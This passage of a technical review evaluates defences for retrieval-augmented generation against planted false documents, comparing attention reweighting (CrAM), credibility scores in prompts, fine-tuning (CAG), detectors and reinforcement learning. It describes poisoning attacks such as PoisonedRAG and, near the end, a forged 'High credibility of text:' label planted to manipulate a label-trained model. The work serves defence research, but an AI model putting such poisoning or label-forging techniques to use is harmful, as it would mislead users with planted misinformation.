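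| Task | No steering | Heads chosen on other tasks | Heads chosen with this task included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefer a new fact to an old one | 58.5% | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Identify a person's occupation from a biography | 87.4% | 93.5% | 95.3% |
| Replace "he" and "she" with "they" | 71.8% | 83.7% | 96.4% |
| Write the answer in valid JSON | 60.0% | 88.2% | 96.6% |
| Give the correct occupation in that JSON | 54.9% | 49.1% | 85.1% |

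Heads chosen on other tasks worked almost as well when the model had to prefer a new fact to an old one, the task closest to RAG. But when the model had to state an occupation in JSON, they made it less accurate than it was without steering. Zhang and colleagues' four tasks differ more from one another than two sets of factual questions do. For a new use of CrAM, it would be reasonable to start with existing heads, then compare them with newly calibrated ones on a sample of real questions.

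### Heads that copy from documents

Research on how models use their input helps explain why a few heads might have large effects. *ReDeEP* (2024), a study of detecting invented facts in RAG answers, examines "copying heads", which bring information from the retrieved documents into the answer. Adding noise to the attention scores of these heads changed the model's predictions significantly more than disturbing a control group of heads.

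*ReDeEP* traces many invented facts either to the model losing information that its copying heads have retrieved or to other parts of the model adding too much of what it learned in training. This suggests strengthening the influence of documents, whereas CrAM weakens the influence of documents with low credibility scores. The two aims are compatible if the system knows which documents to trust, but strengthening every copying head would probably also increase the influence of false documents on the answer.

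CrAM's calibration may well find many of the same heads. It doesn't show that a head responds specifically to falsehoods, because it tests only the effect of hiding false documents, not true ones. A head that copies names, for example, would probably copy a correct name as readily as a wrong one.

If copying heads do overlap with the heads CrAM selects, there may be easier ways to find them. The code listed in Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* entry scores each head on retrieving information from its input, using a test that hides a fact in a long text. According to the accompanying notes, a few samples are enough to detect some of the strongest retrieval heads. This approach needs no false documents, but the retrieval score does not measure how much modifying a head with CrAM would lower the wrong answer's probability.

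*Causal Head Gating* (2025) measures causal effects without target answers. It learns an adjustable gate for each head and uses the gates to classify heads as facilitating a task, interfering with it or irrelevant to it. It can use any dataset on which a model predicts the next token, so an operator could apply it to ordinary documents without having to make up false ones. However, turning down a head's entire output is different from hiding one document from it. A head that copies names would probably be classified as facilitating on ordinary questions, but it could also be one of the main ways a false document changes the answer.

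## How well attention reweighting works in tests

Attention reweighting clearly helps a small open model when one retrieved document is false and the credibility scores are right. It is less clear whether reweighting works better than simpler uses of the same scores, such as deleting low-scored documents or stating the scores in the prompt. Two other groups retested CrAM in 2026 and got less favourable results than its developers had.

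### CrAM's main experiment

Deng and colleagues tested CrAM on 1,000 questions from Natural Questions and 1,000 from TriviaQA, using three open models from 2023 and 2024: Llama2-13B, Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B. For each question, they retrieved four passages from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had GPT-3.5 write three short news items that all supported the same wrong answer. The main experiment used the four passages and one of the news items. They put the news items directly into the model's input, rather than the searchable collection, to control how many the model received.

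The tests compared CrAM with two simpler defences. One states each document's credibility score in the prompt and asks the model to take it into account. The other, exclusion, deletes every document with a score below a threshold.

The false news item cut Llama3-8B's exact-match score on Natural Questions from 33.1 to 16.0. The defences recovered much of the loss:

| Defence | Ideal scores | Estimated scores |
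|---|---|---|
| Scores in the prompt | 29.9 | 24.2 |
| Exclusion | not run | 26.6 |
| CrAM | 36.9 | 30.7 |

With estimated scores, CrAM recovered 14.7 of the 17.1 points lost, while exclusion recovered 10.6 and the prompt 8.2. The order was the same for the other two models and on TriviaQA. CrAM with estimated scores fell short of the clean-input result by 2.1 to 6.3 points across the six combinations of model and dataset. When the researchers added a second and a third false item for Llama3-8B on Natural Questions, CrAM's score fell less than those of the other defences.

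Stating credibility scores in the prompt helped some models much more than others. On Natural Questions, ideal scores raised Llama3-8B's result by 13.9 points, but Qwen's by only 1.7 and Llama2-13B's by 0.6. CrAM's lead over the prompt method was therefore 7.0 points for Llama3-8B, compared with 16.9 for Qwen and 21.1 for Llama2-13B. Attention reweighting can add less to models that follow written scores better.

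The prompt with scores also includes an instruction to output only the answer, which the researchers' ordinary RAG prompt lacks. Exact match penalises extra words, so some of Llama3-8B's gain from the prompt with scores may have come from shorter answers.

### Comparison with deleting documents

Exclusion is CrAM's closest competitor because it uses the same scores and needs no access to the model's attention. These are the exact-match results with estimated scores:

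| Model | Dataset | Exclusion | CrAM | CrAM's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Natural Questions | 21.6 | 23.1 | 1.5 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | TriviaQA | 49.5 | 52.1 | 2.6 |
| Llama2-13B | Natural Questions | 23.7 | 25.1 | 1.4 |
| Llama2-13B | TriviaQA | 54.4 | 56.2 | 1.8 |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions | 26.6 | 30.7 | 4.1 |
| Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | 57.7 | 62.2 | 4.5 |

CrAM scored highest in every comparison, but some of its leads are small enough to be chance. With 1,000 questions, a score has a standard error of √(p(1 − p) / 1,000), where p is the share of correct answers. The standard error is about 1.4 points on Natural Questions and slightly more on TriviaQA. If the two scores came from separate sets of questions, their difference would have a standard error of about 2 points.

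Both defences answered the same questions, which usually makes the comparison more precise. The precision then depends on how many questions only one of them answers correctly. If there were 160 of these, the standard error of the difference would be about √160 / 1,000, or 1.3 points. Llama3-8B's leads would be more than three times the standard error, and the three smallest leads in the table would be less than one and a half times it.

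The six leads out of six are weaker evidence than six independent results would be, because all three models answered the same questions with the same false documents and ratings. GPT-3.5 produced both the documents and the ratings with some randomness, so repeating the experiment could change all six leads together.

The way CrAM normalises scores may also have improved its results. Suppose a rater gives the Wikipedia passages 8, 9, 9 and 10, and the false item 7. Excluding documents with a threshold of 5 would remove none of them, but CrAM would still hide the false item from the selected attention heads because it has the lowest score. This rule suits an experiment in which every input contains a false document.

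Exclusion would have the same advantage if it always deleted the lowest-scored document. Comparing this version with CrAM would help separate the benefit of changing attention from the benefit of ranking the documents.

### When the false document gives away the answer

With ideal scores, CrAM did better than the clean input in four of the six combinations. This is surprising because the clean input has no false document to defend against. It happened because the researchers asked GPT-3.5 to argue for the wrong answer "rather than" the correct one, so a false news item could name the correct answer while denying it. A model using CrAM can still pick up that answer through the attention heads that CrAM doesn't modify.

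Deng and colleagues checked this by replacing the correct answer in the false items with "xxx" and running the test again with ideal scores:

| Model | Dataset | Clean input | CrAM, original items | CrAM, answer masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B | Natural Questions | 27.6 | 29.1 | 25.9 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | TriviaQA | 55.3 | 52.9 | 51.7 |
| Llama2-13B | Natural Questions | 28.9 | 33.6 | 29.9 |
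| Llama2-13B | TriviaQA | 62.5 | 59.9 | 57.9 |
| Llama3-8B | Natural Questions | 33.1 | 36.9 | 33.8 |
| Llama3-8B | TriviaQA | 64.3 | 64.4 | 63.7 |

With the answer masked, CrAM scored below the clean-input baseline in four of the six cases. It stayed ahead by 1.0 and 0.7 points in the other two, which is within sampling error. Masking hardly changed the results of the undefended models, presumably because they mostly followed the false item anyway. But Llama3-8B with credibility scores in the prompt fell from 29.9 to 25.2 on Natural Questions, so this defence had also benefited from the leaked answer.

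With ideal credibility scores, exclusion would delete the one false document and leave the four Wikipedia passages. That is the clean input, so exclusion would match the clean score, though the researchers did not run this test. When the credibility scores are right and the false document does not contain the correct answer, exclusion does about as well as CrAM or better.

The argument for reweighting documents instead of excluding them is that credibility scores can be wrong. If an accurate document gets a low score, exclusion deletes it, but reweighting leaves it visible to some attention heads. CrAM's leads over exclusion in tests with estimated scores seem to support this argument, but those tests used the original news items, which could contain the correct answer. CrAM may have led partly because it keeps that answer in the input, whereas exclusion usually deletes it along with the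 false item.

The masked test gives a rough idea of how much this matters. Masking lowered CrAM's performance by 0.7 to 3.7 points. Subtracting each loss from CrAM's corresponding lead over exclusion leaves CrAM ahead by 1.0 to 3.8 points in three cases and behind by 0.2 to 2.3 points in three others. This probably overcorrects, because exclusion also benefits from the leaked answer whenever it fails to delete the false item. Repeating the comparison with masked items and estimated scores would show whether CrAM still leads.

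### Comparison with scores in the prompt

In tests of CrEst, which scores documents by their similarity to one another, prompting usually worked better than editing attention. Adila and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it contained the reference answer. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B scored 59.7 without CrEst, 61.4 when the researchers used the scores to change its attention, and 64.3 when they put the scores in the prompt and repeated the question with each embedding model's scores. Across three models and four sets of short questions, repeated prompting beat attention editing in 11 of 12 cases, and attention editing beat the model without CrEst in 11 of 12.

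Prompting the model repeatedly and choosing among its answers can remove occasional mistakes even if the credibility scores are useless. The prompted version improved as the researchers added embedding models, and therefore more answers, while the attention version did not improve significantly. If better scores were the main reason for the gain, both versions should have benefited. Prompting the plain model the same number of times would show how much of the gain came from choosing among several answers.

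Another CrEst result needs independent confirmation. Adila and colleagues combined attention editing with InstructRAG, which has the model explain each document's relevance before answering. On Natural Questions, Mistral 7B scored 57.9 with InstructRAG alone and 80.9 with the combination. This 23-point gain is hard to reconcile with the 1.7 points that attention editing added alone. With Gemma 7B, the combination scored 49.0, about 10 points less than InstructRAG alone.

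The main CrEst tests used ordinary search results without planted falsehoods, so many of the unhelpful documents were probably irrelevant rather than false. The tests therefore provide little evidence of how well attention editing would work against a persuasive false document.

Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ReliableRAG*, made a more direct comparison while testing a rival defence that scores individual claims. They used 1,000 questions from each of three datasets, HotpotQA, 2WikiMultiHopQA and MuSiQue, whose questions usually require facts from two to four documents. The language model GLM-4-Flash wrote the false documents and supplied the estimated scores. These are the exact-match results for Llama3-8B, with one false document per question:

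| Dataset | No defence | Prompt, ideal scores | CrAM, ideal scores | Prompt, estimated scores | CrAM, estimated scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 19.3 | 48.4 | 50.8 | 38.5 | 33.4 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 12.5 | 30.7 | 20.0 | 23.4 | 19.2 |
| MuSiQue | 3.3 | 20.1 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 8.3 |

CrAM did better than having no defence in every row, but it usually did worse than a prompt that stated the credibility scores. The results for Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were similar. Over all nine combinations of model and dataset, CrAM did worse than the prompt six times with ideal scores and seven times with estimated ones.

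CrAM's performance also fell slightly more than the prompt's when scores were imperfect, which is when CrAM is supposed to be most useful. Replacing ideal scores with estimated ones lowered CrAM's results by an average of 8.7 points across the nine combinations and the prompt's by 7.2. Poor scores do not explain why Jiang and colleagues got worse results than CrAM's developers, because GLM-4-Flash's document scores had an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.801 for GPT-3.5's scores in the original experiment.

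The type of question may be part of the explanation. If a question requires one document to identify a person and another to give that person's birthplace, hiding either document can make it impossible to answer. A single low rating for an accurate document could therefore cause CrAM to fail. With scores in the prompt, the model can still read the whole document and use it if needed.

The same experiment provides only limited evidence that excluding documents works better than CrAM. Jiang and colleagues built their version of exclusion on top of the prompt with scores. Exclusion and the prompt alone had identical results in six of the nine combinations and differed by at most 0.2 points in the others. The exclusion threshold therefore probably removed very few documents, which makes this in effect a second comparison between CrAM and prompting.

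The false documents could also give away answers here. In an example about a university's mascot, the correct answer is Donald Duck, and the false document says the character was "not Donald Duck but rather Mickey Mouse". This may help explain why some defended models did better with a false document than undefended models did without one. Mistral-7B, for example, scored 45.1 on HotpotQA with a false document and ideal credibility scores in the prompt, but 36.3 with neither. Different prompt wording could also have contributed.

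### Accuracy with and without an attack

The original CrAM experiment always included a false document, so it did not measure how much the defence harms performance when no document is false. *RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) measured this as well as performance under attack, using 100 questions each from Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MS-MARCO. In the main tests, the model received ten documents, one of them planted. The table shows results averaged across the three datasets. The last two columns show results under the PoisonedRAG attack.

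| Model | Defence | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | None | 75.3% | 50.0% | 44.7% |
| Mistral-7B | CrAM | 72.0% | 44.3% | 44.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | None | 80.0% | 53.0% | 40.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | CrAM | 78.3% | 65.0% | 30.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | None | 72.3% | 47.0% | 44.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | CrAM | 68.3% | 61.3% | 25.3% |

CrAM helped two of the models substantially, although the attack still often succeeded. It was useless or harmful with Mistral-7B, lowering accuracy in eight of nine cases across three kinds of attack and three datasets. When the researchers planted two documents from different attacks, the attacks on Mistral succeeded 86% of the time on HotpotQA with CrAM and 80% without it.

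On clean inputs, CrAM reduced accuracy in eight of the nine combinations of model and dataset. The average loss across all nine was 3 points. Each result is based on only 100 questions, so the size of the loss is uncertain, but a loss is plausible given how CrAM normalises scores.

There are reasons to treat this retest cautiously. Its main text does not specify which credibility scores CrAM received, so it is unclear whether the scores were poor or CrAM used good scores poorly. Quan and colleagues also list CrAM among defences that detect and remove documents by checking their consistency, although the published method does not work that way. Their appendix correctly describes CrAM as a change to attention, but the discrepancy leaves some doubt about what they ran. Both retests also come from researchers proposing rival defences, who have less reason to tune CrAM carefully. CrAM's developers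 likewise had less reason to tune exclusion carefully when they tested it.

### Designing a better test

A better test would give every defence the same documents, scores and prompt wording. *Prevented is Not Protected* (2026) tested all its defences on one saved set of retrieved documents and recorded correct answers and refusals as well as successful attacks. Its baselines included a prompt that simply told the model to be cautious about unreliable evidence. Reweighting should be compared with that baseline and with putting scores in the prompt, ordinary exclusion, and deleting the lowest-scored document. Researchers should tune the exclusion threshold on the same validation questions they use to choose CrAM's heads.

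To test whether credibility causes a gain, researchers can shuffle each question's scores among its documents. With one false document in five, the false one would get the low ideal score about a fifth of the time. If hiding a Wikipedia passage made no difference, Llama3-8B's expected exact-match score on Natural Questions would be 0.2 × 36.9 + 0.8 × 16.0 = 20.2. A much higher result would mean that CrAM was helping for some reason other than credibility.

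**Rising score error.** Researchers could start with ideal scores and, for a growing share of questions, swap the false document's score with that of an accurate one. If e is the share of questions with swapped scores, exclusion's result would be

(1 − e) × C + e × W

where C is its score with correct ratings and W is its score when it deletes an accurate document and keeps the false one. CrAM's result would follow the same formula with its own C and W. For CrAM to be worth using, its W must be sufficiently higher than exclusion's to make up for any difference in C. Reporting both numbers would let an operator work out which defence suits a rater with a known error rate. Random swaps would not be enough, however, because an attacker can write documents that a particular rater is likely to overrate.

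The test should vary the number of accurate documents that contain the answer. *Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) found that most Natural Questions searches in its original collection returned only one such document among the top five. Adding more relevant texts to the collection made attacks succeed less often. Four Wikipedia passages against one false item may therefore be a smaller majority than it appears, because some of the passages may not answer the question. A harder version would set one accurate document with a high credibility score against four false ones. A defence that follows credibility should still find the right answer, while one that mainly follows the majority should fail.

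The models in these experiments are now old, so the main test should use recent open models. Some newer models readily change their answers when the prompt states how accurate each source has been, so putting scores in the prompt could compete with attention reweighting much better than it did with Llama2-13B.

In both experiments with estimated credibility scores, the same model wrote the false documents and rated them, and documents generated from one prompt share a style. Both factors could make false documents easier to detect, and testing on real misinformation would remove them. *Beyond Belief* (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-27B and GPT-4o-mini all rated credible news above fact-checked misinformation on every topic, with an average gap of 2.1 to 2.4 points. This is encouraging, but an average gap can hide many individual errors, and a model may have seen well-known false claims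 and their rebuttals during training. A test on real misinformation should therefore include claims that first appeared after the rater's training data ended.

Most of the evidence comes from answers of a few words. CrEst is an exception, since Adila and colleagues also used ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions that need longer answers. For all three models, editing attention increased the share of reference answers that appeared in the responses. Mistral 7B's share rose from 39.4% to 41.3%, but its F1 score for the accuracy and completeness of its citations fell from 32.0 to 30.1. A test of misinformation should also count the claims in a long answer that come from a false document. A language model can do most of this checking if people review a sample. *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) compared a language model's marking with simple text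 matching on short answers and found similar patterns.

A test needs many questions to detect a small difference between two defences. When both answer the same n questions, and exactly one of them is right on a share d of those questions, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is roughly √(d / n). If d is 15%, the standard error is 3.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 1.2 with 1,000. A 2-point lead would equal two standard errors with about 1,500 questions, but an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of that size would require nearly twice as many.

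Finally, the test should measure accuracy on clean inputs, which contain no false documents, using estimated credibility scores that vary as they would in practice. If a defence lowers accuracy by c points on clean inputs and raises it by g points on polluted ones, it improves overall accuracy only when the share of polluted inputs exceeds c / (c + g). In the retest by Quan and colleagues, CrAM lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by 1.7 points on clean inputs and raised it by 12.0 points under the PoisonedRAG attack, so it would break even if about 12% of inputs contained a planted document. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the break-even share is about 22%. An operator who cares more about preventing planted answers than about average accuracy might accept the loss on clean inputs even if a smaller share were polluted.

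## Training a model to use credibility scores

In the original CrAM experiment, stating credibility scores in the prompt hardly helped Qwen1.5-7B or Llama2-13B. Credibility-aware fine-tuning is meant to make a model follow the scores more closely. Pan and colleagues developed the best-known version, credibility-aware generation (CAG), and CrAM's developers claim to outperform the model fine-tuned this way.

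### CAG's training

CAG puts a label in front of each document in the input:

y = LM(x, [c₁, d₁], …, [cₙ, dₙ])

where x is the question, dᵢ is a document, cᵢ is its label and y is the model's answer. The labels are ordinary text, such as "High credibility of text:". Pan and colleagues trained their models in three steps:

1. **Label the text.** They divided retrieved documents into units, some of them whole documents and some single sentences. A retriever scored each unit's relevance to the question, and they sorted the units into high, medium and low credibility.
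2. **Write explanations.** They gave GPT-3.5 the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and asked it to explain the answer using both the text and the labels.
3. **Fine-tune.** They replaced the original answers with these explanations and trained LLaMA-2-7B, LLaMA-2-13B and Mistral-7B to write them, with three passes through the data.

GPT-3.5 used the credibility labels poorly on its own, so it needed the correct answer to write its explanations. The explanations therefore justify an answer it already had, and the trained model learns to write similar ones from only the question and the labelled text.

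The training loss is

L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | x, [c₁, d₁], …, [cₙ, dₙ], y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

where yᵢ is the i-th token of the explanation and θ stands for the model's parameters, which determine the probability p. The loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the next token of GPT-3.5's explanation. A token with a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, while one with a probability of 0.1 adds 2.30. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the total.

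This loss has no separate penalty for using a document with a low credibility label. The model must learn what the labels mean from explanations in which the answer tends to come from documents with high labels.

Pan and colleagues report about 15,000 training examples, but their breakdown by source adds up to 27,440. The smaller figure probably leaves out 12,552 biomedical questions, since the rest come to 14,888. All the labels measured relevance only, so CAG has to apply what it learned about relevance to a different problem when it is given false documents.

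### The fake news test

To test CAG on misinformation, Pan and colleagues took 480 multiple-choice questions from news quizzes published since July 2023, each with four options and one genuine article. Two language models, GPT-3.5 and Qwen, wrote fake news articles and tweets supporting wrong options. Each genuine article was accompanied by one, two or three fakes, so 50%, 67% or 75% of the items were false. The credibility labels were ideal, and an answer counted as correct if it contained the reference answer. Guessing would score 25%.

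| Model | Labels in prompt | 50% false | 67% false | 75% false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-13B | No | 26.3% | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | Yes | 32.5% | 31.0% | 22.7% |
| CAG-13B | Yes | 52.9% | 52.9% | 48.3% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | No | 39.2% | 28.3% | 20.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Yes | 51.5% | 40.2% | 31.5% |
| CAG-Mistral-7B | Yes | 67.9% | 64.0% | 61.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | Yes | 60.4% | 58.8% | 40.8% |

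With 75% false items, labels alone raised LLaMA-2-13B's score by 2.3 points, while CAG-13B scored more than twice as high as the plain model. The CAG models also lost less accuracy as the share of false items grew. However, GPT-3.5 without special training beat CAG-13B at the two lower shares. At 75%, prompting GPT-3.5 to reason about the documents and their credibility raised its score to 45.0%, close to CAG-13B's 48.3%.

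The main results also list a score of 43.0% for plain LLaMA-2-70B when 75% of the items were false, but the detailed results list 19.2% for the same condition. The higher figure would put this larger, untrained model within about five points of CAG-13B. The lower figure is more plausible, because the same model scored only 27.7% when half of the items were false.

CAG-Mistral-7B, the best model, still missed 39% of the questions at 75%, though a model that followed the ideal labels should have got nearly all of them right. Training made the model much more likely to follow the labels, but it still didn't follow them reliably.

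To see how much of the gain came from the labels, Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned a control model, LLaMA-2-7B, on the same questions and documents, but without labels and with the original answers instead of explanations. When the test prompt included labels, the control scored 48.1% and 47.7% at the two lower shares of false items, slightly better than CAG-7B's 47.3% and 46.5%. When 75% of the items were false, CAG-7B scored 44.2%, the control 38.3%, and plain LLaMA-2-7B about 18%. Most of CAG-7B's improvement therefore seems to come from ordinary practice at answering questions from documents.

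CAG's training made a bigger difference in other tests. On questions whose answers change over time, CAG-7B scored 82.6% and the control 58.9%. Some of this gap may be due to answer length, since a longer answer is more likely to contain the right words. On the ambiguous questions in ASQA, CAG-7B's answers were nearly 28 times as long as the control's.

One result casts doubt on the fake news test. When Pan and colleagues deleted the items with low credibility labels, LLaMA-2-13B scored only 17.9% and GPT-3.5 29.1%. Only the genuine article should have remained, and either model ought to be able to answer most questions correctly from it. Perhaps the models often gave answers in a form the marking program did not recognise, such as an option's letter instead of its text. CAG's lead would then partly reflect how it words its answers rather than how well it resists false news.

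### CAG against CrAM

Deng and colleagues compared CAG-13B with CrAM running on Llama2-13B, the model from which CAG-13B was trained. Each input contained four Wikipedia passages and one, two or three false documents, all with ideal credibility scores. CrAM had the higher F1 score in every case. They replaced exact match with a measure that counts an answer as correct if it contains the correct string, because CAG's long answers scored very low on exact match. CrAM led on that measure in most cases.

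F1 also penalises long answers. Suppose CAG correctly explains in 40 words that Sam Altman runs OpenAI. Only two of those words match the reference answer, so precision is 2/40, recall is 1 and F1 is 0.095. If CrAM just answers "Sam Altman", its F1 is 1. The prompt asked both models for "one or few words", but CAG had learned to write explanations. Its low F1 is therefore a poor measure of how often false documents misled it.

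CrAM's lead on the second measure is better evidence, because checking whether an answer contains the correct string favours long answers. This check can also count a wrong answer as correct, for example when a model repeats a false document's denial of the correct answer.

CrAM had an advantage over CAG because its calibration used questions from the test datasets and the same kind of false documents as the test. CAG had not been trained on either dataset or on any fabricated documents.

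CAG's training may even have hurt its performance on this test. In its training data, relevant text had high labels, so it could do well by relying on relevance and giving little weight to the labels. The fabricated documents in the CrAM experiment don't fit that pattern, because they are highly relevant but have low scores. CAG would have been at a further disadvantage if its prompt contained the scores 10 and 1 instead of the three labels it had learned.

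Deng and colleagues conclude that CrAM surpasses supervised fine-tuning, but their experiment shows only that it can beat one published fine-tuned model on short factual questions when the scores are perfect. A fairer test would compare CrAM with the same Llama2-13B fine-tuned on short answers, numerical scores and false documents. It should also include estimated scores, since a model trained to follow labels may lose more accuracy than CrAM when they are wrong.

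The later test by Jiang and colleagues confirms that exact match and F1 are poorly suited to CAG's answers. With one false document and ideal credibility scores, CAG-7B had exact-match scores of 5.8 on HotpotQA, 3.8 on 2WikiMultiHopQA and 1.2 on MuSiQue, and F1 scores of 21.5, 18.2 and 9.5. Jiang and colleagues attribute these results to its long explanations and its difficulty in following instructions. In CAG's own evaluation, which looked for the correct string in the answer and used no planted documents, CAG-7B scored 50.9% on HotpotQA. Jiang and colleagues ran CrAM on newer models than the Llama2-7B behind CAG-7B, so their results are not a fair comparison of the two methods.

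### Training a detector along with the model

CAG depends on another system for its labels. *Why So Gullible?* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2023) trained a model to detect altered documents while it learned to answer questions. The model was Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), in which an encoder reads the question with each document separately and a decoder writes an answer based on all the encoded documents.

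The researchers added a discriminator, a single layer that estimates from a document's encoded form whether someone has altered it. Training the discriminator also changes the encoder, so that the encoded documents carry signs of alteration that the decoder can use. The total loss is

L = L_qa + L_bce + L_contra

L_qa is high when the model gives the correct answer a low probability. L_bce, or binary cross-entropy, is high when the discriminator misjudges individual documents. L_contra compares the documents retrieved for one question:

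L_contra = −log (Σ over altered documents of exp(p) / Σ over all documents of exp(p))

where p is the discriminator's output for a document. This term falls as the altered documents stand out more from the rest. It stops the original documents, which are more numerous, from dominating the training.

Hong and colleagues made false documents by replacing the correct answer with a random name of the same kind, for example changing Michael Jordan to Kobe Bryant. They then tested FiD on Natural Questions with five documents per question. They also added the discriminator's predictions to the prompt of GPT-3.5, a closed model that they did not train. The table shows exact-match scores.

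| Documents altered | FiD | FiD with discriminator | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with FiD's verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3 | 63.2 | 53.2 | 56.3 |
| 15% | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.0 | 49.2 |
| 25% | 40.0 | 45.6 | 37.8 | 41.6 |
| 35% | 30.6 | 36.4 | 24.2 | 28.6 |

The discriminator helped both FiD and GPT-3.5 when some documents were false, and barely reduced FiD's performance when none were. GPT-3.5 improved much less when the researchers prompted it to find the altered documents itself. When 25% of the documents were altered, 96% of those that FiD's discriminator flagged were altered, compared with 32% of those that GPT-3.5 flagged. Flagging at random would have given 25%.

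However, the discriminator detected only 65% of the altered documents. When 35% of the documents were altered, GPT-3.5 scored 28.6 with the discriminator's judgments and 36.8 with no documents at all. A detector that rarely flags accurate documents can still leave a model worse off than without retrieval if it misses a third of the false ones.

Swapping names also leaves clues that a skilled writer would remove. In one altered passage, Patrick Denham founded Victoria's Secret, but the text still mentions "his wife Gaye Raymond", a trace of the real founder, Roy Raymond. A detector could learn to spot these mismatches without learning anything about the facts. Hong and colleagues found such mismatches in 27.5% of a sample of altered documents.

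For a harder test, they had GPT-4 write more natural false versions, and trained the discriminator on similar ones written by GPT-3.5. The discriminator raised FiD's average score by 1.3 points on Natural Questions and 5.6 on TriviaQA. Each average came from 256 questions, so the smaller gain could easily be due to chance.

A discriminator trained only on Natural Questions also helped on TriviaQA when both datasets used swapped names. But handling both swapped names and rewritten documents required training on both kinds of falsehood. In these tests, training transferred more easily to new questions than to new kinds of falsehood, and new kinds of falsehood are the harder problem for an operator who doesn't know what an attacker will write.

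### Reinforcement learning

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to imitate a given text. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a reward function scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Two recent methods use reinforcement learning to change how much a model relies on retrieved documents, although neither trains the model on credibility scores.

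*Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduces Knowledgeable-R1. As Jiang and colleagues describe it, the method trains a model to balance retrieved text against what it already knows, and to fall back on its own knowledge when the text is misleading. They tested a version based on Qwen2.5-7B with one false document per question:

| Model | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | MuSiQue |
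|---|---|---|---|
| CAG-7B, ideal scores | 5.8 | 3.8 | 1.2 |
| Self-RAG-7B, no scores | 18.3 | 5.8 | 6.6 |
| Knowledgeable-R1-7B, no scores | 26.8 | 18.0 | 11.2 |

Self-RAG is an earlier method that trains a model to judge whether it needs to retrieve documents and whether its output is relevant. Knowledgeable-R1 had the best exact-match scores of the three, but it started from a newer model than the other two, which used Llama2-7B. Knowledgeable-R1 received no credibility scores, so its task was harder than CrAM's, whose input identified the false document.

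A model that falls back on its own knowledge, like a rater that does so, may reject accurate news more recent than its training data. Credibility scores could help by showing the model when a surprising claim comes from a reliable source.

*CTRL-RAG* (2026) trains a model to rely more on the documents that support an answer. In outline, its reward is

reward = P(answer | supporting and noisy documents) − P(answer | noisy documents only)

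Suppose that the supporting documents name Altman as OpenAI's chief executive, and a false document among the noisy ones names Cook. These are invented probabilities for the two answers:

| Answer | With all documents | With noisy documents only | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Cook | 0.1 | 0.7 | −0.6 |

The reward is higher for "Altman" because the model needs the supporting documents to reach that answer. It would also discourage answers that depend on a false document, provided the noisy set contains one. If the noisy documents are only irrelevant, training does not teach the model to resist falsehoods.

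*CTRL-RAG* aims to make answers faithful to their context, using a reward that requires someone to mark the supporting documents in advance. A model trained this way might follow a false document even more readily when no accurate one is present.

A reward could more directly teach a model to use credibility scores. Developers could mix true and false documents, attach scores that are sometimes wrong, and reward only correct answers. If the scores in training were as unreliable as those in use, the model could learn to weigh them as evidence rather than always follow them. Neither CAG's evaluation nor the work on the two reinforcement-learning methods tests this approach.

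### Costs and risks of training

**Data and computing.** CAG's training data required labels for every document and an explanation from GPT-3.5 for every example. Developers can reuse that data, as Pan and colleagues did with three models, but must repeat the training for each model. Updating all of a model's parameters typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter, or 208 gigabytes for a 13-billion-parameter model, compared with 26 gigabytes to run it. CrAM also has to be calibrated for each model, but that takes only a few hours on one graphics processor.

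Once trained, a CAG model receives credibility labels as text, so it runs on standard software without any changes to its attention. An operator who uses the same model to answer millions of questions may find this simpler than maintaining modified attention code.

Outside developers cannot apply CrAM to a closed model, but they could fine-tune it on credibility labels if its provider allows this. Otherwise, they can train a small detector and put its predictions in the closed model's prompt, as Hong and colleagues did.

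Fine-tuning can weaken a model's other abilities. CAG, for example, gives long answers to prompts that ask for a few words. The damage was more obvious in the control model, which was fine-tuned on the original answers. It scored 65.0% on RGB, a test with many irrelevant documents, while plain LLaMA-2-7B scored 75.3%. CAG-7B scored 89.7%, so the result depends heavily on the training examples. Pan and colleagues tested only question answering, so whether their models became worse at other tasks, such as programming, is unknown. An operator can switch CrAM off for those tasks, but would need to keep a copy of the original model to undo fine-tuning.

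Jiang and colleagues argue that fine-tuned models generalise poorly when real questions differ from their training data. CAG's results are more encouraging, because the model was trained on relevance labels but still did well when the labels also reflected a document's age. The fake news results are weaker evidence, because the control model did so well on them.

A model trained to obey credibility labels could also be easier to manipulate with forged ones. Since CAG's labels are ordinary text, an attacker could write "High credibility of text:" in a planted document, just before the false claim. CrAM avoids this attack because its scores never appear in the input. A CAG developer could remove such phrases from retrieved documents, or mark the real labels with a reserved token that documents cannot contain. Neither would help if the scoring system gave the planted document a high label.

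## Attention defences that need no credibility scores

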